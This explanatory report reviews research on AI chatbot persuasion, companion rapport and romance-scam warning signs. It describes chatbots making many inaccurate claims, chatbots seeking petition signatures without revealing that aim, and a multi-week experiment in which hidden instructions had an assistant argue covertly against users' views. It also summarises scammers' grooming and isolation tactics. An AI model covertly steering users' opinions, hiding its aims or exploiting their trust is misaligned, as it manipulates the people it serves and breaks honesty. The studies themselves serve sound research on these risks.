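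Hackenburg and colleagues think that outside studies like these, the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people to sit through a long political discussion. A companion AI has an advantage there because its users come back anyway. That would give it more chances to argue, but it wouldn't make any one argument more convincing.

### Facts worked better than listening

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies. Chatbots given the simplest strategy, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 pp. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 pp, the most of any strategy.

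The strategy closest to building rapport was deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for doorstep conversations. The chatbot drew out and listened to the person's views before making its case. Canvassers usually exchange personal stories as well, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested storytelling separately. Deep canvassing was significantly less persuasive than the bare instruction, and so was moral reframing, in which the chatbot ties its argument to values the person already holds.

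This suggests that rapport doesn't make persuasion stronger, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. In a conversation of seven exchanges, a chatbot that uses three to listen has only four left to argue. A companion that has already listened for months can use all seven to argue. People may also care little about being heard by a machine they have just met.

Facts seemed to persuade people because the chatbots could produce so many of them. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the fact-heavy instruction, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

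Many of the extra claims were wrong. In fact-checking, 62% of that model's claims were rated accurate when the model concentrated on facts, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 percentage points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Closeness could still matter, since someone who trusts a companion may be slower to check its claims. These experiments couldn't detect such an effect, because people had little opportunity to check anything during a nine-minute survey conversation.

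Other teams disagree about whether facts make chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues, whose experiments covered 12 models and three elections, also found that chatbots persuaded better when they used evidence. But when Chen and colleagues gave their own chatbots the same fact-heavy instruction Hackenburg and colleagues had used, it made no difference overall. It seemed to make Claude slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The effect of asking for facts evidently depends on what the model would have done without the instruction.

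To see what else might explain the differences, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten habits of argument. One was "rapport and affirmation", which meant validating the user's concerns or feelings. It was among the seven habits associated with larger changes of opinion, while challenging and rebutting the user was associated with smaller ones. This is the most favourable evidence for rapport in any of the AI experiments, but the team didn't control which habits a chatbot used. The changes of opinion could therefore have caused the rapport, because a chatbot has more to affirm and less to rebut when the user is coming round to its view.

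Human persuaders seem to do better by acknowledging the other person's view than by reciting facts. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes research where ordinary people tried to change one another's minds. Personal stories and respect for the other person's perspective worked best, while bombarding people with facts to prove them wrong did not work. A person who recites 25 statistics in nine minutes probably seems to be showing off, but a chatbot that does the same may not.

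### Knowing the user

An AI companion could also fit its arguments to a user better than a stranger could, because it has records of things like her divorce, her sister's illness and her trouble with the rent.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a model's persuasion. They told the model what the person thought and why, trained models on conversations that included people's age, party and other details, and used such details to select the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than 1 point. Other changes had much larger effects. For example, the effect of a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 to 9 points when software generated at least a dozen possible replies each time and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive.

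Some studies have found larger benefits. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more influenced by messages that ChatGPT had matched to their psychological profiles, including when they decided how much to pay or donate. Work by Lin and colleagues suggests caution about such results. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three of Lin and colleagues' experiments, but every chatbot in those experiments used it. A fourth experiment included a chatbot that didn't personalise, and found no significant difference between it and the one that did.

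A chatbot gains little persuasive power from knowing someone's age, party and opinions. A companion chatbot can also know what a user fears, which participants in these experiments had not told the chatbot. An argument that draws on a person's fears might work differently from one that mentions their occupation, but it might also alarm them.

### A good listener changes no more minds

The most direct test of rapport used human persuaders. In *Listen for a change*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) arranged roughly ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration between professional canvassers and 1,485 people in the US. Deep canvassing normally combines a story with good listening, so it's unclear from its successes which one changes people's minds. Santoro and colleagues therefore randomised separately whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented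 immigrant and whether they listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgement.

In this experiment, the story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, both immediately and five weeks later, but it worked just as well when the canvasser hadn't listened well. There were good reasons to expect listening to help, since it might make people think harder about the subject, feel less defensive or have a higher opinion of the persuader. Good listening did make participants think more and view the canvasser more favourably.

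People can therefore come to like a persuader more without becoming easier to persuade. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that chatbots will exploit rapport, because the researchers randomly assigned who received good listening and still found no gain in persuasion. The result is limited, though, because a ten-minute call with a canvasser who listens well produces goodwill but not attachment. According to AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds*, the finding applies at least to deeply held political attitudes. A good listener might more easily persuade someone who has no firm view on an issue such as rent control.

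Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Harmony in Political Discourse*. People who were listened to attentively and without judgement in political conversations became more open to those who disagreed with them, but their own political attitudes did not change. There was some, though inconsistent, evidence that they were also more willing to talk again. If that effect is real, good listening could help a persuader indirectly by making a second conversation more likely.

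### Having something in common

Scammers invent a character to appeal to the target, often someone of similar age with similar hopes. An operator could do the same with a chatbot persona. In politics, though, similarity seems to add little to persuasion once two people are talking.

*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed eight American experiments with 6,139 participants. In six, canvassers discussed immigration, abortion or transgender rights with voters at their doors. The other two paired Democrats with Republicans on video calls. Who talked to whom was random or nearly random. The canvassers shifted attitudes by about 0.10 SD on average, and the effect was only 0.007 SD larger when the canvasser and the voter were of the same race. Matching people by age or gender made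 no meaningful difference either.

Before seeing the results, 80% of the campaigners and academics in a small survey had predicted that a canvasser of the same race would be more persuasive. The data didn't support this prediction, but they are consistent with a benefit of up to 0.06 SD, more than half the average effect. Only 5% of pairs matched on race, gender and age, too few to show whether matching on all three would help.

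Broockman and colleagues explain the result with a theory of how people process arguments. In this theory, people judge the argument itself when they are thinking hard, and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be part of their group. A conversation forces people to think because they have to reply, so the shortcuts influence them less.

If this is right, then because liking the speaker is also a shortcut, experiments on overt persuasion would be measuring its effect where it matters least. In covert persuasion, a companion chatbot might mention rent control in passing while the user is thinking about her sister, and she might accept the remark because she trusts the chatbot. None of the experiments on listening or similarity tested that situation.

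### Warmth can backfire

Yazan and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth directly. They told 407 UK adults about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then answered again after questioning an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

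The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or didn't tailor its explanations to the person's work, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by 7.2 points, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.1. The warm, tailored version was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

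Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have come across as cold but competent, which is what people want in an adviser on flood defences. Praise and references to participants' hobbies may also have made the assistant seem to be trying to win them over. The ratings of trust fit this explanation. Among participants who thought the assistant equally competent, those who felt more emotional trust in it changed their views less. But participants gave these ratings after deciding where they stood, so the ratings can't show what caused what.

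The experiment is weak evidence about companions. Its "warmth" consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, which is very different from months of attentive conversation, and participants already rated the neutral version as fairly warm. The city was invented, so they had no opinions about it and no stake in it. The statistical evidence for both penalties was also fairly weak (p = 0.03 for each), and neither remained significant when the team allowed for differences in the length and readability of the answers. The experiment does show that friendliness isn't automatically persuasive and that crude friendliness can work against a persuader.

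The assistant's style didn't affect what people decided either. With every version, between 38% and 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, although they had just read the experts' advice and the assistant hadn't told them to reject it. Even a chatbot that built no rapport could get about two in five people to abandon the experts' advice, which again leaves little for rapport to add.

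In a longer trial, lasting four weeks, Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people liked warmer chatbots more than colder ones, by 5.4 points out of 100, but didn't find them more helpful. Users apparently kept their affection for the chatbot separate from their judgement of its usefulness. If they also judge its political arguments separately, warmth would have little effect on how persuasive those arguments are, however attached people became.

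### From opinions to actions

These experiments measured opinions, but campaigns often want people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults to test whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes about a cause such as child poverty, facial recognition or the voting system, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The chatbots had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim. To sign a petition, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

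| What people did | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the organisation behind it | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus they donated | +4.9 pp | Not measured |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models, strategies and charity choices, and some of the petitions changed. The extra donation was only about eight pence. Still, the increase of 13 to 20 percentage points in signatures is comparable to or larger than the effect in most experiments with canvassers and direct messages.

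In the second experiment, the team compared eight strategies for getting people to act. The most effective let the model freely combine all the others, and raised petition signing by 23.7 pp. Next came helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 pp) and leading them from small commitments to larger ones (20.6 pp). Leading people through small commitments draws on foot-in-the-door research, which also explains why romance scammers begin with small requests. Supplying facts about the issue came last, at 16.2 pp, although it was among the best strategies for changing people's opinions of the petition.

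The first experiment had shown the same split. Instructions to use facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both produced almost the same number of extra signatures. The types of conversation from which participants said they had learned a lot tended to change attitudes, but how much they said they had learned had no clear connection with signing.

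Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they don't mean that people sign petitions regardless of what they believe. They are also imprecise, because with only eight strategies to compare, a true correlation as high as 0.7 could easily have produced a figure of 0.18. And since every strategy raised signing by a similar amount, there were few differences in signing that attitudes could explain. The finding that facts worked well for changing attitudes but poorly for changing behaviour is more convincing, because it appeared in both experiments.

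The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A campaign could therefore gain a lot from a chatbot that mobilises supporters who haven't yet acted, even if it never changes anyone's mind.

### Why closeness might matter more for action

This division suggests the hypothesis that closeness to an AI companion may do little to change what people believe, but more to get them to act on beliefs they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments didn't vary closeness, so they don't directly support this hypothesis.

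Part of the argument is that people who already agree need a reason to act today, and perhaps someone who will notice if they don't, more than they need facts. A survey chatbot talks to each person once, for seven minutes. A companion could wait for an evening when the user has time, help her plan and ask the next day how it went. It could also start with people who are more sympathetic to the cause. Companions tend to agree with their users, which makes them poor at converting opponents but shouldn't stop them from encouraging someone to do what she already thinks is right.

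The scam research points the same way. The victims Whitty studied sent money because a person they loved seemed to need help, not because someone had persuaded them that sending it was a good idea. Some users of AI companions also feel responsible for them, like the student who stopped talking about his studies to ask his companion what was worrying it. Such a user might sign a petition or go to a march as a favour to the companion, because it seemed to care about the cause. Liking someone is an ordinary reason to do them a favour, but a much worse reason to change one's opinion of their views on housing. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail also fits, because he had his plan before he had his companion, which may then have strengthened his resolve.

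There are several reasons to doubt that rapport makes political persuasion stronger. The eight strategies appealed to different motives, including guilt, sympathy and self-image, but their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 percentage points. Appealing to affection might make just as little difference. A stranger already raises signing by about 20 percentage points, so a friend may not be able to raise it much further. Pressure from a companion can also backfire. When De Freitas and colleagues' chatbots acted hurt, users became more inclined to quit. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tested only easy actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus. Closeness might matter more for actions that take a lot of time or money or put someone at risk, where a stranger's request would probably fail.

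### The experiment nobody has published

To settle this question, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to build a real bond with a chatbot over weeks or to go without one, then measure how much the same political argument changed each group's views. No published experiment appears to have done this.

A few studies come close. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults each talk to one AI model about one subject once a week for four weeks. The subjects were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about maths. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how human the AI seemed, and said how they would split an imaginary €100 with a charity. The paper describes the data but doesn't estimate how persuasive the conversations were. Other researchers can use the data to see whether people who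 found the AI more human also reported changing their minds more, but not whether one caused the other, because the study didn't set up a closer relationship for any group. The set-up was also unlikely to build rapport, because hidden instructions told the model to point out the fallacies in the participant's argument in the opening exchange of every session.

Velez and colleagues' experiment came closer to the order of events in a scam, since participants used the chatbot for four weeks before it began covertly trying to persuade them. Because all participants had those four weeks, the experiment can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the arguments. Kirk and colleagues' unpublished results on policy views may partly help to separate the two.

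A proper test would need at least four groups. Half of the participants would spend some weeks with a chatbot designed to form a bond, and half with a more distant one. Within each half, the chatbot would argue against rent control with some people and never mention it to the others. Suppose that support then fell by 12 points among those who heard the argument from the close chatbot and by 8 among those who heard it from the distant one. Suppose also that, among people who never heard the argument, support fell by 2 points with the close chatbot and did not change with the distant one. The argument would then have lowered support by 10 points with the close chatbot and 8 with the distant one, so closeness would have added 2 points to its effect. Comparing only the two groups that heard the argument would overstate this as 4 points.

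The researchers would also have to decide whether to pay people to keep talking. Payment would ensure that everyone hears the same number of arguments, so any difference between the groups would come from how convincing people find them. Unpaid people with the distant chatbot would probably stop sooner and hear fewer arguments, which would make the result harder to interpret but closer to what happens with a real companion.

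## What happens when a chatbot argues covertly for weeks?

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues gave several thousand American voters an AI assistant and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some participants' views without telling them it was doing so. Few experiments resemble the example of the companion that keeps returning to rent control as closely.

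### How the experiment worked

The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The assistant ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and worked much like ChatGPT. It could search the web and talk aloud, and participants could import a summary of their preferences from a chatbot they already used. In the first four weeks, the team paid participants to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

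In early August, the team randomly split 3,160 of these people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the system prompt now instructed the assistant to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever it could do so naturally, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey, while the other two groups chatted about autumn. Throughout the eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

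Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which people already ask assistants about.

### One conversation did more than eight weeks

The team measured attitudes with three questions about UBI. It also treated the answers to one of them, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as votes in a hypothetical yes-or-no ballot.

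| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the imaginary vote | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| "Trying to persuade me" | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have pushed each estimate. The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, since its interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The covert effect on the imaginary vote could easily be zero.

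Among 1,000 users, the 1 pp effect of covert argument means ten more people on the chatbot's side, though the true figure could be anything from 16 fewer to 37 more. The 21 pp effect of open argument means 210 more, but only if an operator can persuade all 1,000 users to sit through a political argument. If only 50 did, and they moved as much as the people in the survey, about ten would change sides, the same number as from arguing covertly with all 1,000.

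The comparison somewhat favors overt persuasion, because the team measured its effect within minutes of the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered a suitable opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. These people were in the subgroup because of what they chose to talk about, so the larger effect is only a hint that timing matters.

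Overt effects also fade. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, an instruction to defend social media shifted views by 0.17 SD at first, by 0.10 SD three weeks later and by a negligible 0.03 SD by the final survey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 12.9 percentage points just after a conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later. The effect of an overt conversation about UBI in early August would probably have been much less than 0.36 SD by the end of September.

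Weekly surveys during the experiment found no detectable effect from the covert chatbot in any week and no clear sign of one building up, although in principle such a chatbot could make up for fading effects by repeating its arguments until polling day. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey of all participants four weeks after the end because the covert effect was so small, so the experiment can't show how long either effect on UBI attitudes lasted.

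### The argument seldom came up

The team had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to have at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. It then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. A company that wanted more chances to bring up a topic could change its home page in the same way, and few users would find it odd.

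Even with this help, the assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, or just over two of the roughly 65 that the average person in the covert group had over the eight weeks. It clearly argued its assigned side in only about half of those conversations, so just 44% of the group ever saw the intended argument.

The assistant could also argue for UBI more easily than against it. When someone worries about losing a job, the assistant has an obvious reason to mention a guaranteed income, but it can hardly criticise the idea without first explaining it. Its critical remarks often began by granting the policy's advantages. Opponents of UBI moved by 0.057 SD and supporters by only 0.022 SD, even though supporters moved more in the overt conversation. By the same logic, the woman who complains about her rent would be easier to nudge towards rent control than away from it.

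### People who met the argument barely moved

If the only problem had been a lack of openings, the people who did meet the argument should have moved about as much as those in the overt conversation. The team checked this with a simple division. Among people who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on people who never met the argument, the whole average shift must have come from that 51%:

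0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD per person reached

That is about a fifth of the overt effect, so even a chatbot that reached every user would need remarks about five times as persuasive to match one overt conversation.

In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. But the people who encountered UBI in covert conversations did so in nearly four of them on average, so they read very roughly 200 words about it. That is close to the overt figure, although the overt chatbot presumably made some of its case in sentences that didn't name the policy. The same number of words seems to have less effect when scattered through conversations about something else.

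Making the argument more often didn't help either. The team used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make it. The third of people with the most predicted chances were no more persuaded than the third with the fewest, even though they encountered the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times.

The models could persuade people. In a separate test with paid volunteers, a single conversation about UBI shifted views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The social media pilot also used a hidden instruction, and it had a clear effect when the team paid people to discuss social media. The covert arguments seem to have been weak because the chatbot made them in passing remarks.

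A remark from a familiar assistant in the middle of another conversation was not unusually effective, at least when people had known the assistant for a month or two and trusted it moderately. This suggests that shortcuts, such as liking the speaker, are not a powerful influence on people whose minds are on something else.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than those with an unmodified assistant to say that their assistant was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. These differences were 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and each was only just statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions it had asked. People in the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Their reluctance to continue did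 not lead them to leave, but they were being paid to stay.

Covert argument produced about a tenth of the attitude change that the overt conversation did, and about a tenth of the suspicion. Hiding the argument therefore gained the operator very little, because users seemed to notice it roughly in proportion to how well it worked. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, since one group was judging weeks of use and the other a chat it had just finished. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

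### Did trust make any difference?

Among people who had trusted the assistant before the covert phase, views moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD among those who had not. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether rapport aids persuasion, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The result doesn't show that trust is irrelevant, either. A range calculated from the p-value is consistent with trust adding as much as 0.13 SD, several times the average covert effect of 0.034 SD, but also with trust slightly reducing the effect. The team didn't assign trust at random, so trusting people may also have differed in other ways. The heaviest early users of the platform moved more than others too, but most of the differences between such groups were too uncertain to interpret, because the experiment was large enough to detect the average effect but much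 too small to show which users it came from.

### How often politics comes up

Openings were scarce for other topics as well as UBI. On the experimental platform, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. Economic problems accounted for 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work for 4.5%.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives similar figures for ordinary users. In a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. If 1,000 people each had 65 conversations, as in the experiment, about 3,700 would touch on politics, public policy or social issues, about 330 would be about elections or voting, and six or seven would ask for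 a voting recommendation.

Estimates of how much chatbot conversation is political depend on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrow definition and found that politics made up about half a per cent of American conversations in April and May 2026, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used a much broader definition, which included help with government forms. It found political content in 3.3% of conversations in a large public collection of ChatGPT logs and 3.9% in one from a site for comparing models. Across all the collections, about 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

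These are shares of conversations, and a larger share of people will raise politics at some point. The shares also rise sharply when people vote. On the day of the November midterms, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote if the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure.

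Velez and colleagues ended their experiment five weeks before that surge. They note that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That seems less true of someone who has never heard of either candidate for judge and asks a chatbot which is better. This person has asked for a full answer, so the chatbot doesn't need to raise the subject covertly. If the operator had biased that answer, its effect might be closer to that of an overt conversation than a passing remark about UBI. The operator could do this at scale only during the few days that matter most in an election.

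### Would a companion do better?

The experiment probably underestimates what a companion chatbot could do. It used an assistant whose early tasks involved trips and economic data rather than anyone's private life, whereas some companion users have confided in a chatbot for months or years. The covert instruction was also deliberately mild, and the team didn't train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company might. The assistant argued about one named policy, but a chatbot could encourage general distrust of landlords or officials without waiting for a particular topic to come up. Questions about UBI wouldn't detect this, though such a broad slant would leave traces in the chatbot's answers on many subjects.

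A companion might get more openings for political argument because people talk to it for longer. Zu found political content in 2.6% of ChatGPT conversations in which the user sent one message, but in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Many of the long conversations probably involved working through a problem, such as an appeal against an official decision, whereas an equally long conversation about a divorce could contain no politics. The count also excludes politics in role-play, which is common on companion apps.

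A companion might do worse, mainly because people who want comfort give a chatbot fewer chances to mention economic policy than people who ask it about jobs and prices, and the mention would be more jarring. The experiment also had advantages that a companion would lack. The team paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, picked an issue that was easy to bring up, and changed the home page when chances to raise it ran short. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on a more familiar and divisive issue.

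An operator could respond by having the chatbot push harder. To estimate how users might react, the team took opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies using the overt persuasion instruction. It then scored both sets with a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. When the new reply brought up universal basic income (UBI), the covert reply scored higher in 80% of cases. The team did not test this on users, but the prediction fits the ratings of the overt conversation, which people found far more biased.

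In the Talk2AI study by Carrillo and colleagues, hidden instructions barred the model from letting the user change the subject, and each session ran for a fixed ten exchanges, so anyone who stayed was sure to be exposed to its arguments. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weekly sessions. Some may have left because of technical faults or a lack of time, and the study had no comparison group that was free to change the subject, so the drop-out can't be attributed to the insistence alone. Still, a companion company that lost users at a similar rate would soon run out of people to persuade.

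A companion chatbot could plausibly find more openings for political remarks, since its users come back for months and its operator decides what appears on the screen. More openings alone wouldn't achieve much, because extra remarks had no measurable further effect in the experiment. For the effect to be large, closeness would have to make each remark several times more persuasive, and the comparison between trusting and less trusting users is too imprecise to show whether it can.

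## What warning signs did victims report?

People whose assistant covertly argued against their views noticed only a little bias. Victims of romance fraud often noticed much more but continued the relationship anyway. The fraud victims' accounts come from interviews, complaints to the authorities and banks' case files. Few of these sources compare fraudulent relationships with honest ones, so they show which signs were common among victims but rarely how reliably a sign indicates fraud.

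### Early love and excuses for not meeting

In the interviews and support-site posts that Whitty analysed, scammers typically declared their love within a week or two of first contact. One man was discussing marriage within the first few weeks. At about the same time, the scammer would suggest moving from the dating site to email or instant messages. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025), a review of 50 studies of scammers' methods, lists leaving the site as a separate step between first contact and grooming.

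The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, examined complaints of at least 2,000 characters from people who lost money in 2022. About 40% mentioned WhatsApp, Google Chat or Telegram, according to the FTC's *Romance scammers' favorite lies exposed* (2023). The figure doesn't show at what point the app came up.

Offenders presented moving to private channels as a sign of commitment. In the interviews described in Business Report's *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break hearts*, they spoke of becoming "exclusive" and "serious". The move also took the conversation off sites that ban requests for money. One victim, whose partner had quickly asked to switch to personal email, said they would never do that again.

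The excuse for not meeting was often part of the invented identity. The FTC found that a posting to a faraway military base was the most common excuse, and that work on an offshore oil rig was also common. Some scammers watched victims through a webcam without appearing on camera. Whitty advises daters to insist on meeting within a month and to move on if the other person finds reasons not to. Refusal to meet has better support as a warning sign than most, because genuine online daters usually meet within weeks. However, *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, found some in which the fraudster and the victim had met in person.

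Victims recognised other signs only when they looked back. When Whitty asked whether their partner had confided as much as they had, they often realised they had revealed more. The woman who sent over £90,000 in a weekend recalled telling the scammer that she dreamed of living in France. He asked how much money she had, and she told him. He then said he wanted to marry her and put in the same amount. She later described this as a trap, but told Whitty that at the time she was "walking on air".

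### Secrecy and distance from friends

Carter (2021), in *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit*, examined a single fraud in which the offender urged secrecy to protect the relationship and the victim's happiness. She identifies isolation as a key tactic. Some of the scammers Whitty studied kept victims quiet by admitting that the money they wanted help with was not entirely legal. The victims then feared incriminating themselves if they reported their suspicions.

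Many victims openly told family and friends that they had fallen in love, and a few organised family events to introduce their new partner. For some, the more visible sign was the time the relationship took up. One woman's children were used to seeing her absorbed in the computer as soon as the scammer came online.

Friends could be wrong too. After one woman received a huge box of flowers, two boxes of chocolates and a teddy bear, a friend who had been more detached about the relationship said she could no longer deny the man was genuine. The woman then began sending money. The FTC advises people to tell friends or family about a new love interest and to take any concerns seriously. This is sensible, but a friend's approval is weaker evidence than a friend's doubts, because the friend has usually heard only what the victim believes.

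### Small requests, deadlines and anger

Before asking for money, some scammers asked for a present such as perfume or a mobile phone. The FCA found that the first payments were often small too, which probably helped to build trust and avoid attention. One victim lost over £72,000 in a year through 403 payments, which averaged about £180, so a typical payment would not have looked alarming by itself. Pressure to raise money is a clearer sign, but it tends to come late. In a quarter of the 60 cases, the fraudster had pressured the victim into taking out loans, borrowing from friends and family or selling possessions.

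In nearly a quarter of the complaints about romance scams in 2022, the scammer claimed that a friend or relative was sick, hurt or in jail, according to the FTC. The next most common lie was an offer of investment advice. People watching for pleas for help could easily miss this warning sign because the offer looks like a favour.

Deadlines left victims little time for doubts. One scammer gave a woman an hour and a half to find £2,500 for supposed diplomatic seals. She ran to the bank for an overdraft, then home for her identity documents, then to the post office, all within an hour. She told Whitty there was "no time to think".

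Some scammers reacted angrily to doubt or refusal. One man told Whitty that he started asking questions when the story became "a little bit too much". His supposed partner accused him of not caring, which gave him a reason to leave, and he did so without paying. When another scammer broke up with a woman, she wanted to save the relationship, so she protested, made up with him and sent the money.

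The numbers are incomplete. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. People who complain have also already recognised the fraud. The FCA reviewed only cases in which the victim lost money, not those that banks had stopped. Whitty omitted themes that fewer than 10% of participants mentioned and didn't report how common the others were.

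### Why people explained the signs away

Most of the signs had an innocent explanation. Soldiers serve abroad, and some couples fall in love within a fortnight. Older men told Whitty that they were unlikely to attract a beautiful woman under 30 in real life, but hoped this time it was possible. A victim who considers each sign separately may never consider them together.

Carter said in an interview with Mastercard that bluntly telling victims they are being defrauded can reinforce their denial, because the conversations seem normal. Wang (2023) writes in *Research reveals online romance scammers' tactics, and how to defend against them* that scammers encourage victims to think they hold more power than they do. People who feel in charge have less reason to look for signs of pressure.

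Some victims also hide the signs from others. In 42% of the cases the FCA reviewed, or about 25 people, the victim gave the bank a misleading explanation, often under the fraudster's influence. One produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. Bank staff missed signs too, although they weren't emotionally involved. One victim told them that cryptocurrency was the only way to pay a "partner" in the military in Iraq, and they approved the payment even though the evidence included screenshots of the conversations.

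The best evidence on how people explain away signs of an AI comes from Gressel and colleagues' seven-day trial, in which volunteers messaged a person and an AI posing as one. The AI sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, but people readily accepted its apologies for being forgetful. The few who became suspicious had usually noticed how much it seemed to know. One volunteer found the partner's answers so kind that they asked whether he was using AI. He replied that he was typing between work projects. The volunteer believed him, and became more convinced as he talked about missing his parents and getting bored working from home.

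After the trial, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, in which people who knew about the AI reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or excused.

Hindsight bias is probably only part of the explanation. It can make a clue seem more obvious than it was, but it wouldn't by itself lead people to the right partner. If all 22 people had guessed at random, at least 20 would have been right only about six times in 100,000. The conversations must have contained real clues, which people could use once they knew what to look for.

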